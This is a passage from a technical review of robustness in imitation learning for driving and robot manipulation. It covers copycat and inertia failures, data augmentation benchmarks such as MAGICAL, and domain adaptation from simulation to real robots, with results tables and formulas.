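Dense traffic alone more than halved success in the familiar town. On empty streets, success was higher in a new town with new weather than in a new town with familiar weather, as earlier CARLA studies had also found. Higher scores in dense traffic are possible on this benchmark. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports near-perfect control on NoCrash, well above CILRS, from an agent trained with reinforcement learning.

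Many of the failures came from what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car standing at a red light nearly always remains still in the next frame. Because the policy takes the car's speed as an input, it can learn to apply no throttle when the speed is zero. If the car then stops for any reason, it may never start again. The researchers counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

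Codevilla and colleagues found that inertia failures increased with the amount of training data in some conditions. On empty streets in a new town with new weather, ten times more data raised timeouts, which include these failures, from 4% to 42% of trips, and success fell from 91% to 55%. In the new town with familiar weather, however, the same increase in data lowered timeouts from 13% to 8%. They attribute the harm to the data growing faster in volume than in variety, which made the most common behaviour dominate training even more.

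CILRS partly remedies this by training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image. This pushes its visual layers to represent things that explain speed, such as free road or a traffic light, and reduces its dependence on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, the extra task raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still stopped and never restarted.

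Network depth mattered too. On the same data, an eight-layer CNN mostly learned the stretches where the demonstrator stood still at traffic lights. The 34-layer network did much better, but a 50-layer network did clearly worse than the 34-layer one. Such comparisons need repeated training, because chance has a large effect. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS 12 times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They estimated the resulting variation in success at 42% in dense traffic, and at 38% when the network started from pre-trained weights. In empty streets, pre-training cut the variation from 23% to 4%. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one hit other vehicles more often and the other kept stopping in safe situations.

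### The copycat problem

Several past frames reveal more about a policy's previous action than a single speed reading does, so the policy can infer that action in detail and fail as in the yellow-light example. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and then pulls away, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on one frame out of about 300, but it never pulls away when it controls the car. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and can be inferred from the observation history.

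They tested this on six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but no velocities. In all six tasks, the actions of policies trained on two consecutive frames were easier to predict from past actions than the expert's were. In Hopper, the prediction error was about one-eighth of the expert's. Some policies for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never started to move.

Their remedy adds an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. An encoder E turns the frames into features e, and a decoder F turns these into an action. The adversary D receives μ, the average value of the features before the method adds noise, together with the correct current action:

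$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation error. The second limits the total information the features carry. The third rewards the encoder when the adversary fails to recover the previous action. The adversary needs the current action as an input because the two actions are usually similar. Without it, the encoder would have to hide everything about the previous action, including information needed to predict the current one. With it, the encoder only has to hide what the current action doesn't already reveal about the previous one.

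The average rewards below come from five training runs per method. DAgger had 1,000 expert queries, except in Humanoid, where it had 500,000. The expert could observe the full state.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with adversary | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
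| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The adversary raised the reward in every task without any new data. In Hopper, a version with the adversary but no general information limit had ten times the plain two-frame policy's prediction error on test demonstrations, but more than twice its reward. Ranking the two by open-loop error would therefore have favored the worse policy. The remedy has not worked as well with camera input, where Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement.

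### Does removing history solve it?

A policy that sees only one frame and no speed reading can't copy its previous action. Wang's driving results seem to support removing history for this reason, but the robot results don't. In four of the six robot tasks, the one-frame policy, which can't tell how fast its joints are moving, did clearly worse than the two-frame policy, even though the two-frame policy suffered from copying. The two were too close to tell apart in Hopper and Humanoid. The gap was clearest in HalfCheetah, where the one-frame policy scored −38 and the two-frame policy scored 820.

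In driving, a single image likewise doesn't show other cars' speeds, and using one does not prevent the inertia problem if the policy also receives its own speed. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input because without it the policy could not learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Whether history helps therefore depends on how much the current observation leaves out and how easily the policy can exploit its past actions. Replacing stacked frames with a recurrent network did not resolve this in Wen and colleagues' tests. The recurrent policies did about as well as the two-frame ones in some tasks and much worse in Ant and Walker2d, so claims that recurrent networks learn causal structure call for caution.

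### Changing the destination but not the past

Most tests of copying use recordings in which a car's past largely determines its future. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tried to remove that dependence. They kept the first second of movement from 3,888 real traffic scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset and added other reachable destinations, such as a left turn where the driver had gone straight, which produced about 9,100 tests. The planner, MTR, had learned by imitation to predict several possible paths from past movements and a map. A destination counted as reached if the planner came within two metres of it.

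| Planner | Goals | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, most likely path | original | 51% | 12% | 4% |
| Imitation, most likely path | original and new | 21% | 14% | 4% |
| Imitation, path nearest the goal | original and new | 31% | 16% | 9% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | original | 58% | 27% | 14% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | original and new | 50% | 22% | 27% |

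The fall from 51% to 21% is weak evidence of copying, because MTR's inputs do not include the goal and so do not indicate when the test requires a left turn. If MTR reached 51% of the original goals and none of the new ones, its overall rate would be about 22%. Zhou and colleagues recognise that this comparison is unfair and also report a version of MTR that follows whichever predicted path ends nearest the goal. That version's 31% success rate is better evidence of a limited range of behaviour, though some of the new goals may be harder to reach.

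The combined planner uses MTR's internal features, but it also receives the goal and is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching it. On the full set, it reached many more goals than imitation alone, but it collided more often and left the road three times as often. Reinforcement learning without the imitation features reached only 4% of goals. Because the combined planner had new inputs and a new training method, these results don't show whether it improved by copying less. Running MTR with its history hidden or altered would have tested that more directly.

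### What breaks a false cue

More recordings of the same kind preserve the cue. Recording ten times as many red lights yields about ten times as many frames in which a stationary car stays put and ten times as many in which it starts, so the proportion that misleads the policy is unchanged. Ordinary image augmentation has the same limitation, because recolouring the street or shifting the view changes neither the speed reading of zero nor the "wait" label. Codevilla and colleagues found image augmentation less important than earlier studies had. Their demonstrations also included recoveries from artificial steering errors, but those errors did not change how strongly being stationary predicted remaining stationary.

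DAgger can break that relation. If the car remains stationary at a green light, the expert labels each frame "accelerate", so the previous action becomes a poor predictor of the correct one. This probably explains part of DAgger's strong results in the robot tasks. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the starting state to identify inputs that the policy should ignore, without expert queries or rewards. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a true cause, and applied it to two simple control tasks. The method needs observations already separated into meaningful variables.

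Changing the policy's inputs takes less effort, provided the designer knows or can find the misleading one. Randomly hiding past observations during training gave only partial gains in de Haan and colleagues' tests and performed poorly in Wen and colleagues'. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate network that receives the positions of surrounding vehicles and chooses the car's speed. A controller then compares the chosen speed with the actual speed. Compared with an earlier imitation method in CARLA, inertia failures fell from 40% to 6% in the training town and from 30% to 7% in a new one. Collisions fell from 25% to 14% in the training town and from 44% to 31% in the new one. Collisions need to be measured as well because a car driven at constant speed had no inertia failures but collided on 71% of trips.

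Samsami and colleagues credit causal discovery for their method's gain, but most of it must come from other parts of the design, perhaps from keeping the car's own speed out of the network that chooses its next speed. The method keeps only two of 128 image factors, chosen because their past values help predict speed. A version that used all 128 had nearly the same total failure rate, at 22% compared with 20% for the two-factor version in the training town, and 42% compared with 38% in the new town. Selecting factors helped more when the researchers adapted the policies to a third town with only 100 samples, where the failure rate was 29% with selection and 38% without it.

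*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026), a method for robot arms, tries to identify irrelevant inputs during ordinary imitation training. It learns a table of weights that controls how much of each input reaches the policy. The weights in each row must sum to one, so giving more to one input leaves less for the rest. In tests, the weights suppressed distractor objects and background colours. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the abstract reports at least 30% improvement over other methods under changed conditions and the introduction reports about 9%. The method is suited to filtering out false cues that predict the expert's action less reliably than the true causes do. A brake light or a previous action can predict it more reliably, and then the imitation error used to train the weights would favour the false cue.

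## Data augmentation: the MAGICAL benchmark and later manipulation studies

Image augmentation does little to stop a policy from relying on false cues, but it should help more when only the scene's appearance differs from the demonstrations. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested this by changing one aspect of a task at a time.

### Eight tasks in a flat world

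MAGICAL takes place in a two-dimensional workspace where a small robot with a gripper pushes blocks around. The blocks come in four shapes and four colours, and some tasks add coloured goal regions. In the simplest two tasks, the robot pushes a block into the opposite corner or drives into a goal region. In the others it has to:

- push all blocks of a region's colour into that region
- arrange the blocks in a line
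- find a duplicate of a given block
- remove the one block that doesn't match its region's colour
- sort the blocks by colour
- sort the blocks by shape

Each run earns a score from 0 to 1.

The researchers recorded every demonstration of a task from one fixed starting arrangement and used ten of them in each training run. They tested the policy in that arrangement and in altered versions with the same goal. The Jitter version moves the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range, while the Layout version places them anywhere. Other versions change the colours, the shapes, the number of blocks, or friction and motor strength. The last version combines all the changes that apply to the task.

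The policy was a CNN that received the current frame and the three before it. Augmentation shifted the images by up to 5% of their size, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, changed the colours slightly and added pixel noise. The action labels stayed the same. The scores below are averages over the tasks, with five training runs per task. The Layout and Shape columns each leave out one task to which the change does not apply.

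| Behaviour cloning | Original setting | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All augmentations | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Colour jitter and noise only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| No augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| All augmentations, eight tasks at once | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| All augmentations, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

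Augmentation raised the average score in every setting. The score in the original setting rose by 0.09, and only the Jitter score rose by much more (0.19). The score for new colours rose by 0.06, so the gap between familiar and new colours did not shrink. The score for new layouts hardly changed.

Toyer and colleagues suggest that shifts and rotations helped the policy cope with small deviations from the demonstrated motions. This would also explain the gain in the original setting, where the policy's own errors cause such deviations.

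The averages combine tasks with very different results. With all augmentations, the policy scored 0.98 in the original setting when pushing a block to the corner and 0.16 when sorting by colour. Augmentation doubled the Jitter score in the duplicate-finding task, from 0.38 to 0.76. It lowered the colour score in the task of driving to a goal region from 0.75 to 0.60, although scores in that task also varied considerably between training runs.

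### What an altered copy can teach

Training on altered images labeled with their original actions teaches the policy to ignore those alterations, roughly within the range it has seen. MAGICAL's image shifts of up to 5% are about as large as the displacements in the Jitter test, where augmentation helped most.

The colour jitter was much milder than the colour test. It rotated hues by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees of the 360-degree colour circle, which is too little to turn a red block green. Colour jitter and noise without shifts and rotations left the colour score at 0.33, the same as no augmentation. This is evidence only against colour changes of that size. The only gain on new colours came from adding shifts and rotations. Toyer and colleagues speculate that these led the network to detect edges and corners while relying less on any one colour channel.

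A new layout is a different problem because the robot has to move differently. Training on slightly shifted images with unchanged actions doesn't teach the policy how to reach a block on the other side of the workspace. When the task was to remove the mismatched block, the robot drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started.

The two sorting tasks show the same limit. When the policy sorted by colour, it scored 0.17 with new shapes, which don't affect the correct pushes, and 0.01 with new colours, which do. When it sorted by shape, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.01 with new shapes. The score also fell to 0.06 with new colours, so the policy had not learned to ignore colour, which is irrelevant to that task.

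Practice in the original setting was not enough for a policy to handle new layouts or colours. A policy trained with GAIL had practised recovering from its own errors, but always with the same arrangement of objects. It scored 0.72 in the original setting and 0.69 under Jitter, but only 0.22 with new layouts and 0.27 with new colours.

To teach new behaviour, augmentation has to change the action along with the image. Pomerleau did this for steering by calculating a new label for each shifted road image. A similar calculation works for a robot arm if the position of the object is known:

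$$T'_t = T_{\text{new}}\,T_{\text{old}}^{-1}\,T_t$$

Here T_t is the gripper's target position and orientation at step t of the demonstration, and T_old and T_new describe where the object was and where it is now. If a cup stands 10 centimetres further left and faces the same way, every target in the grasp also moves 10 centimetres left.

Wang (2025), in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, uses this method to generate large simulated training sets from a few human demonstrations. The method requires a task that divides into a known sequence of steps, each tied to one object. *MobileVISTA* (2026) also changes images and actions together, for mobile robots. It redraws the robot at its new joint angles so that the image matches the action.

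### More tasks and a different view

Toyer and colleagues also trained one network on all eight tasks, with separate weights for each task only in the last layer. This exposed the network to more colours, but with new colours its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.30, and its score on the duplicate-finding task fell from 0.60 to 0.31.

They suggest that the policy may have used colour to tell the tasks apart. Each task had a single starting arrangement, so its colours could identify it, and changing them would then mislead the policy. Less training per task may also have contributed, since the number and size of the training batches stayed the same and each task received about an eighth as many examples as when trained alone.

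Changing the view had a clearer effect. The default egocentric view keeps the robot at the same position and orientation in every image, while the alternative shows the whole workspace from a fixed viewpoint. On new layouts, policies scored 0.14 with the egocentric view and 0.04 with the fixed view.

Most of the difference came from the task of driving to a goal region, where the egocentric policy scored 0.48 and the fixed-view policy scored 0.09. The egocentric policy tended to turn until the region was in the middle of the image and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. The fixed-view policy often spun in place or got stuck in a corner. With new colours, the fixed-view policy did slightly better on average, scoring 0.42 against 0.39.

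On new layouts, the choice of view made a difference of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for all the augmentations together. The choice of view is part of the architecture in the broad sense.

### Which changes are hard for a real robot

MAGICAL uses simple shapes, so it doesn't measure how often each kind of change makes a robot fail in a real room. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a robot that picked up an object named in an instruction. The robot's policy was a transformer, a network built around attention, trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations.

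| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractor objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera direction | 45.8% |

The researchers ran 12 trials in each of two or three new settings per change, so the first few rows are too close to rank. The drop for table textures and camera directions is much larger. The new backgrounds and table textures were made from the same patterned paper, so the pattern itself can't explain why new table textures were harder. The training data contained many backgrounds, but only three tables and one camera direction.

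In simulation, Xie and colleagues varied the number of training environments while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. With 5 environments, the most harmful kind of change lowered success by about 40 percentage points, while with 100, no kind of change lowered it by more than 10. On the real robot, adding demonstrations of other skills, such as opening a fridge, in other places also improved picking under changed conditions.

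Combining two changes was usually no harder for the policies than the harder change alone. In simulation, the success rate for 16 of the 21 pairs tested was within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone.

The study compared random crops, which shift the image, with distortions of brightness, contrast and colour. Crops helped most with new camera directions and new table textures, while the distortions helped with textures. The researchers had not expected crops to help with textures, but shifts and rotations had similarly improved the colour score in MAGICAL. Augmentation can therefore help somewhat with changes it does not sample, but neither study isolated the cause, and the benefit is hard to predict.

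### Stronger alterations in newer studies

Later work confirms that augmentation has narrow effects, but it shows much larger gains on changed appearance than MAGICAL did because it uses much larger alterations. Wang tested how narrow the effects are by training a separate policy on each kind of variation, testing each policy on all of them, and averaging success rates over six simulated tasks.

| Change in the test | No added variation | Trained with varied camera | Trained with varied lighting | Trained with varied table texture | Trained with varied table height |
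|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Lighting | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Table texture | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Table height | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Each policy improved by 0.20 to 0.63 on the change it had trained on, but by at most 0.07 on any other change. Training with varied camera positions halved success under new lighting, perhaps because spreading the data over 100 positions left few examples from each. Wang concludes that the variations reinforce one another, but these results give little support for that. Of the changes tested, only table height requires different motions, and success on it improved because the generated demonstrations included those motions.

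Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, compared mild and strong alterations of the same demonstrations. With random crops alone, new lighting lowered success by 39 percentage points and new backgrounds by 72. Adding colour jitter cut the lighting loss to 10 points but the background loss only to 64. Blending each training image half and half with an unrelated picture cut the background loss to 26 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages colour jitter, because the researchers used it only in a short final phase of training.

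Their own method measures how strongly each pixel affects the network's visual features, then preserves the influential pixels and blends over the rest more heavily. This cut the background loss to 19 points and the loss from distractor objects to 10, compared with 22 for uniform blending. A possible weakness is that the method preserves whatever pixels the policy relies on, such as a brake light, even if the expert did not use them.

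These experiments also allow a rough comparison of augmentation and policy design, in which the choice of augmentation mattered far more than the choice among the three designs tested. Zhuang and colleagues trained a simple feedforward policy, a recurrent policy and a diffusion policy, all with similar image networks. With crops alone, the policies lost an average of 52 to 66 points to backgrounds and distractors. With selective blending, all three lost between 13 and 15 points.

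Large-scale pre-training does not make augmentation unnecessary. Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, fine-tuned a pre-trained VLA on 1,793 demonstrations of three real tasks. Their software keeps the robot and the task objects, generates a new setting around them and renders it consistently for every camera. Replacing half of the real data with such copies, at the same total volume, had these effects:

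| Test condition | Real data only | Half real, half augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| New distractor objects | 18.0% | 45.3% |
| Steel instead of wooden surface | 50.7% | 67.3% |

Each figure covers 150 trials but only one trained policy per task and data mix, so part of the difference could come from random variation between training runs. The benefit was also uneven, and in the original setting, success at placing a cup on a saucer fell from 86% to 72%.

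Tandon and colleagues found that a far simpler method did surprisingly well. It distorted everything except the robot and the task objects, without generating realistic scenes, and achieved 52.0% success with distractors and 48.0% on the steel surface. Their own method reached 66.0% and 60.7% in that comparison, but with three times the original data volume instead of twice.

Augmented policies can still fail when several conditions change at once. In robot-arm tests that combined new backgrounds, lighting and distractors, *RoboAug* (2026) reports 9% success without augmentation and 18–31% with earlier augmentation methods. Augmentation also adds little when the demonstrations are already varied enough. *ExoGS* (2026) found only marginal benefits from varying object positions, which the original recordings already covered well.

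### Choosing examples by their effect on the policy

Random augmentation produces many images that the policy already handles. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, a paper from July 2026, instead select altered examples according to how much they change the policy's actions. They start with a trained policy and render each demonstrated situation twice, once in its original form and once with a change that shouldn't affect the action, such as a new table colour. The average difference between the two predictions is the action drift:

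$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left\lVert N(a_t^{\text{altered}}) - N(a_t^{\text{original}})\right\rVert$$

N puts all parts of the action on a common scale, and n is the number of time steps compared. If a new table colour changes the predicted action by 0.3 in one direction and 0.4 in another, the drift at that step is 0.5. Calculating the drift requires no test runs or new expert labels.

Drift predicted failure well in two simulated tasks, passing a cube between two arms and stacking cubes. Across 22 altered conditions, the rank correlation between drift and failure rate was 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking, where 1 would mean that the conditions fell in the same order on both measures.

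Choosing only the highest-drift examples can produce many instances of the same failure, so D'urso and colleagues favour examples that change the policy's actions in different ways. They fine-tuned each policy on 20 selected examples for passing or 30 for stacking, labelled with the expert's original actions. The table gives average success over three training runs. "Seen" refers to the 22 conditions used to generate the examples, and "unseen" to new colours, shadows and distractors.

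| Added examples | Passing, seen | Passing, unseen | Stacking, seen | Stacking, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 20 or 30 at random | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 20 or 30 with highest drift | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 20 or 30 with varied effects | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 500 at random | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Of the small sets, those selected for varied effects worked best, and in the passing task they nearly matched 500 random examples on the seen conditions. Success in the original setting stayed about the same. In the stacking task, as in Wang's results, the benefits were narrow: using 30 examples of only one kind of change always resulted in no successes in at least one other condition.

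Drift is an open-loop measure, so it can miss small errors that accumulate once the policy acts. It can also flag harmless changes, such as a switch from one good grasp to another. The method has not yet been tried on a real robot.

In both tasks, policies trained on the 500 random examples did better on unseen conditions than policies trained on the small selected sets. Selection reduces the number of examples needed for changes the engineer thought to generate, but it can't add changes that are missing from the pool. In the worst unseen stacking condition, the policy trained on the selected examples succeeded in only 2% of runs.

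## Domain adaptation: from recorded driving to interaction, and from simulation to real robots

Domain adaptation uses data from the new setting, so an engineer doesn't have to list in advance how that setting will differ, as they would with augmentation. The setting of the original demonstrations is called the source domain, and the new setting is called the target domain.

### The main methods

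Feature alignment splits the policy into an encoder E, which turns an observation into features, and a head F, which turns the features into an action. The aim is for features from both domains to have the same distribution, so that the head receives familiar input in the target domain. One version trains an adversary D, as Wen and colleagues did against copying, but here the adversary estimates the probability that a set of features came from the source:

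$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(F(E(o)),a)\big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\log D(E(o))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\log(1-D(E(o)))\big]\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary imitation error, which needs expert actions only from the source. The part in large brackets is close to 0 when the adversary identifies the domain almost every time, and about −1.39 when it can do no better than output 0.5. Each training round first updates the adversary to raise this value. It then updates the encoder and head to reduce the imitation error, and the same update changes the encoder to lower the bracketed value. λ sets the balance between reducing the imitation error and lowering the bracketed value.

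Image translation changes the pictures rather than the features. One network learns to redraw simulated images until a discriminator can't distinguish them from real photographs. A second network learns to reverse the change, and training penalises any difference between the original and the restored image, which discourages the first network from discarding the scene's content. The engineer then trains the policy on the redrawn images with the simulator's action labels. These labels remain correct only if the redrawing leaves the important objects in place. If it removes a pedestrian the car was braking for, the image can still look real, but the label "brake" no longer matches it.

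Joint training mixes demonstrations from both domains, so it requires some expert actions from the target domain. Adaptation during use corrects a deployed policy, either by updating the network's weights on incoming data or by changing which of the network's proposed actions the machine carries out.

### When alignment removes what the policy needs

These methods rely on the two domains sharing a rule for the correct action, at least after adaptation has removed differences in appearance. With z for the features, the assumption is

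$$p_{\text{source}}(a\mid z)=p_{\text{target}}(a\mid z)$$

Joint training can work despite some exceptions, because the target demonstrations show the policy where the rule differs. The policy still needs features that distinguish those cases.

Suppose a policy learns to brake in a simulator with dry roads, where the expert starts braking 20 metres before a stopped car. The real roads are wet and require 40 metres, and the only visible sign is a shine on the asphalt. The shine helps the adversary identify the domain, so the encoder learns to remove it. The alignment then succeeds by the adversary's measure, but wet and dry scenes at 30 metres have the same features. The head produces the same action for both, so the car drives on along the wet road when it should already be braking.

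Alignment can also fail when the expert follows the same rule in both domains but situations occur at different rates. Suppose the expert brakes in half of the simulated frames and a tenth of the real ones. If the policy is accurate in simulation and the feature distributions match perfectly, it will brake in half of the real frames, so at least 40% of its actions there will be wrong. Paired observations of the same situation in both domains prevent this error because they show which simulated and real features should match.

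### BridgeSim: from recorded driving to interaction

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to study why driving policies that score well in open loop fail in closed loop. It rebuilds recorded traffic scenes in a simulator, where the policy controls the car. Other vehicles can replay their recorded movements, react to the car by simple rules, or deliberately create dangerous situations. The main test has 421 scenes from the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM.

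Every frame receives a score. It is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, runs a red light or drives in the wrong direction. Otherwise it is a weighted average of lane keeping, time to a possible collision, and comfort. The driving score for a run is

$$S = R\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

where R is the share of the route completed, s_t is the frame score and T is the number of frames. A car that drives faultlessly but covers only half its route scores 50 out of 100.

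Over eight seconds with replayed traffic, the recorded human driver scored 91 and the eleven policies scored between 26 and 65. Zhao and colleagues link the low scores of UniAD (31) and VAD (26) to their training in CARLA, whose artificial scenes and traffic differ from the recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, because LEAD (26) and DiffusionDriveV2 (30) trained on NAVSIM's real recordings and did no better.

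The researchers trace the failures to two causes. One is observational domain shift, in which the encoder fails to extract lanes and vehicles from unfamiliar images. To isolate it, they kept the car on its recorded path and changed only the images. They measured how far the closest of the policy's proposed paths was from the expert's path over the next four seconds. Performance fell sharply with the new images.

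To correct this, they trained a calibrator on NAVSIM frames paired with simulator images of the same moments. It uses flow matching, a method that learns how to move gradually from one distribution to another. Let z₀ be the features to convert and z₁ the matching features that suit the policy. The calibrator v learns the direction between them at points along the way:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(z_t,t)-(z_1-z_0)\rVert^2,\qquad z_t=(1-t)z_0+t z_1$$

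In use, the calibrator starts from the simulator's features, follows the learned direction in small steps, and passes the result to the unchanged policy. An additional loss keeps features from different situations apart. Calibration recovered most of the lost accuracy, but correcting the images alone did not prevent closed-loop failure.

Zhao and colleagues call the other cause objective mismatch. The policies had learned to produce and rank complete four-second plans for recorded situations. In closed loop, the car follows only the start of a plan, often for half a second, before the policy makes a new one, and other drivers may react. To measure the effect, the researchers had each policy propose the same kind of plans, but the car chose among them using either the policy's own ranking or the simulator's actual frame score. Once runs lasted longer than the four-second plans, the gap between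 the two methods widened and open-loop scores became much worse predictors of closed-loop scores.

DiffusionDriveV2 illustrates the mismatch. It extends an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, with reinforcement learning on an open-loop reward. This training raised the planner's NAVSIM score, but in BridgeSim's reactive traffic DiffusionDriveV2 scored 31.9, compared with 45.3 for DiffusionDrive.

Aligning features can't correct a policy's ranking of plans, so Zhao and colleagues added a new way to choose among them. At each decision, their method predicts the score of every proposed plan only up to its last step. It also keeps the previous plan unless a new one scores higher over the period both cover, which reduces erratic switching. Neither change requires retraining the policy. The table shows driving scores before and after adding the full method, including the calibrator.

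| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 → 67.8 | 45.3 → 62.7 | 38.7 → 55.0 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 → 61.5 | 31.9 → 54.0 | 28.2 → 47.6 |
| RAP | 52.1 → 80.9 | 60.0 → 79.1 | 51.8 → 65.9 |

The gains suggest that the policies often proposed better plans than the ones they ranked highest. Letting them propose more plans also helped under the new scoring, but had no similar benefit under the original rankings.

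But some of the improvement follows from the design of the test. The method selects plans using the same frame score that makes up much of the final result. It also assumes access to an accurate map, the car's exact position, and the speed and acceleration of nearby vehicles. In reactive traffic, DiffusionDrive's score for staying on the drivable area rose from 85.5 to 95.6, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 95.4 to 96.9. The map could explain much of that difference. The ride also became rougher in replayed traffic, where one of DiffusionDrive's comfort scores fell from 91.6 to 36.2.

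### Joint training for a real robot

Robot researchers often want to move a policy in the opposite direction, from simulation to the real world, because simulated demonstrations are inexpensive to produce. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to train π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on four tabletop tasks. The study also tested OpenVLA.

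Real-only fine-tuning used 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task. Supervised joint training added 1,000 simulated demonstrations, which software generated by replaying and varying the real ones. Its loss was

$$L_{\text{joint}}=\alpha L_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{real}}$$

where α is the share of simulated data. For picking up an object and placing it in a bowl, α was 0.5. With 50 real demonstrations, training therefore drew each real one 20 times as often as each simulated one.

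Reinforcement-learning joint training started from the resulting policy and let it practise in simulation for a reward. To keep the policy suited to the real robot, the researchers retained the imitation error on real demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{RL}}+\beta L_{\text{real}}$$

Here β sets the weight of the real data. The simulator used the same robot model and control commands as the real setup, and roughly the same camera position. The researchers tuned the simulated joints until the robot's hand stayed within about 2 centimetres of its real path in a test recording. Most correct motions were therefore similar in both domains, as domain adaptation requires. The researchers did not match textures or lighting.

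*Beyond Imitation*, a workshop version of the same study by Shi, Chen and colleagues, reports how π0.5 performed under two shifts in the pick-and-place task, unseen objects and unseen starting poses. The real demonstrations had shown toy fruit and vegetables, while the unseen objects included bowls and gloves. For the unseen starting poses, the researchers moved the gripper by 5 centimetres and rotated it by 30 degrees. Drops are in percentage points from the original conditions.

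| Training | Original conditions | Unseen objects | Drop | Unseen starting poses | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 71.9% | 25.0% | 46.9 | 40.0% | 31.9 |
| Supervised joint | 68.8% | 31.3% | 37.5 | 55.0% | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning joint | 81.3% | 56.3% | 25.0 | 70.0% | 11.3 |

Simulated demonstrations raised success by 15 points for new starting poses and 6 points for new objects. Reinforcement learning added another 15 points for new poses, but it also added 12.5 under the original conditions, so most of its benefit for poses may reflect better general performance. For new objects it added 25 points, twice its gain under the original conditions.

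These comparisons use one trained policy per method. Each policy had 64 trials under the original conditions, so the difference between 46 successes for real-only training and 52 for reinforcement learning could easily be chance. The averages over the four tasks are more convincing. π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of trials with real-only training, 45.9% with supervised joint training and 66.1% with reinforcement learning. For OpenVLA, the rates were 9.1%, 40.0% and 64.0%.

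### Real data, visual variety and practice

The three methods differ in several respects at once. Shi and colleagues ran further tests with π0.5 under the original conditions that help to separate them:

| Training data and method | Pick and place | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 71.9% | 0% |
| Real demonstrations plus 1,000 visually altered copies | 67.2% | not tested |
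| Real and ordinary simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 10% |
| Real demonstrations plus simulated runs from a policy trained by reinforcement learning | 75.0% | 20% |
| Reinforcement-learning joint training | 81.3% | 65% |
| Reinforcement-learning training without real demonstrations | 6.3% | not tested |

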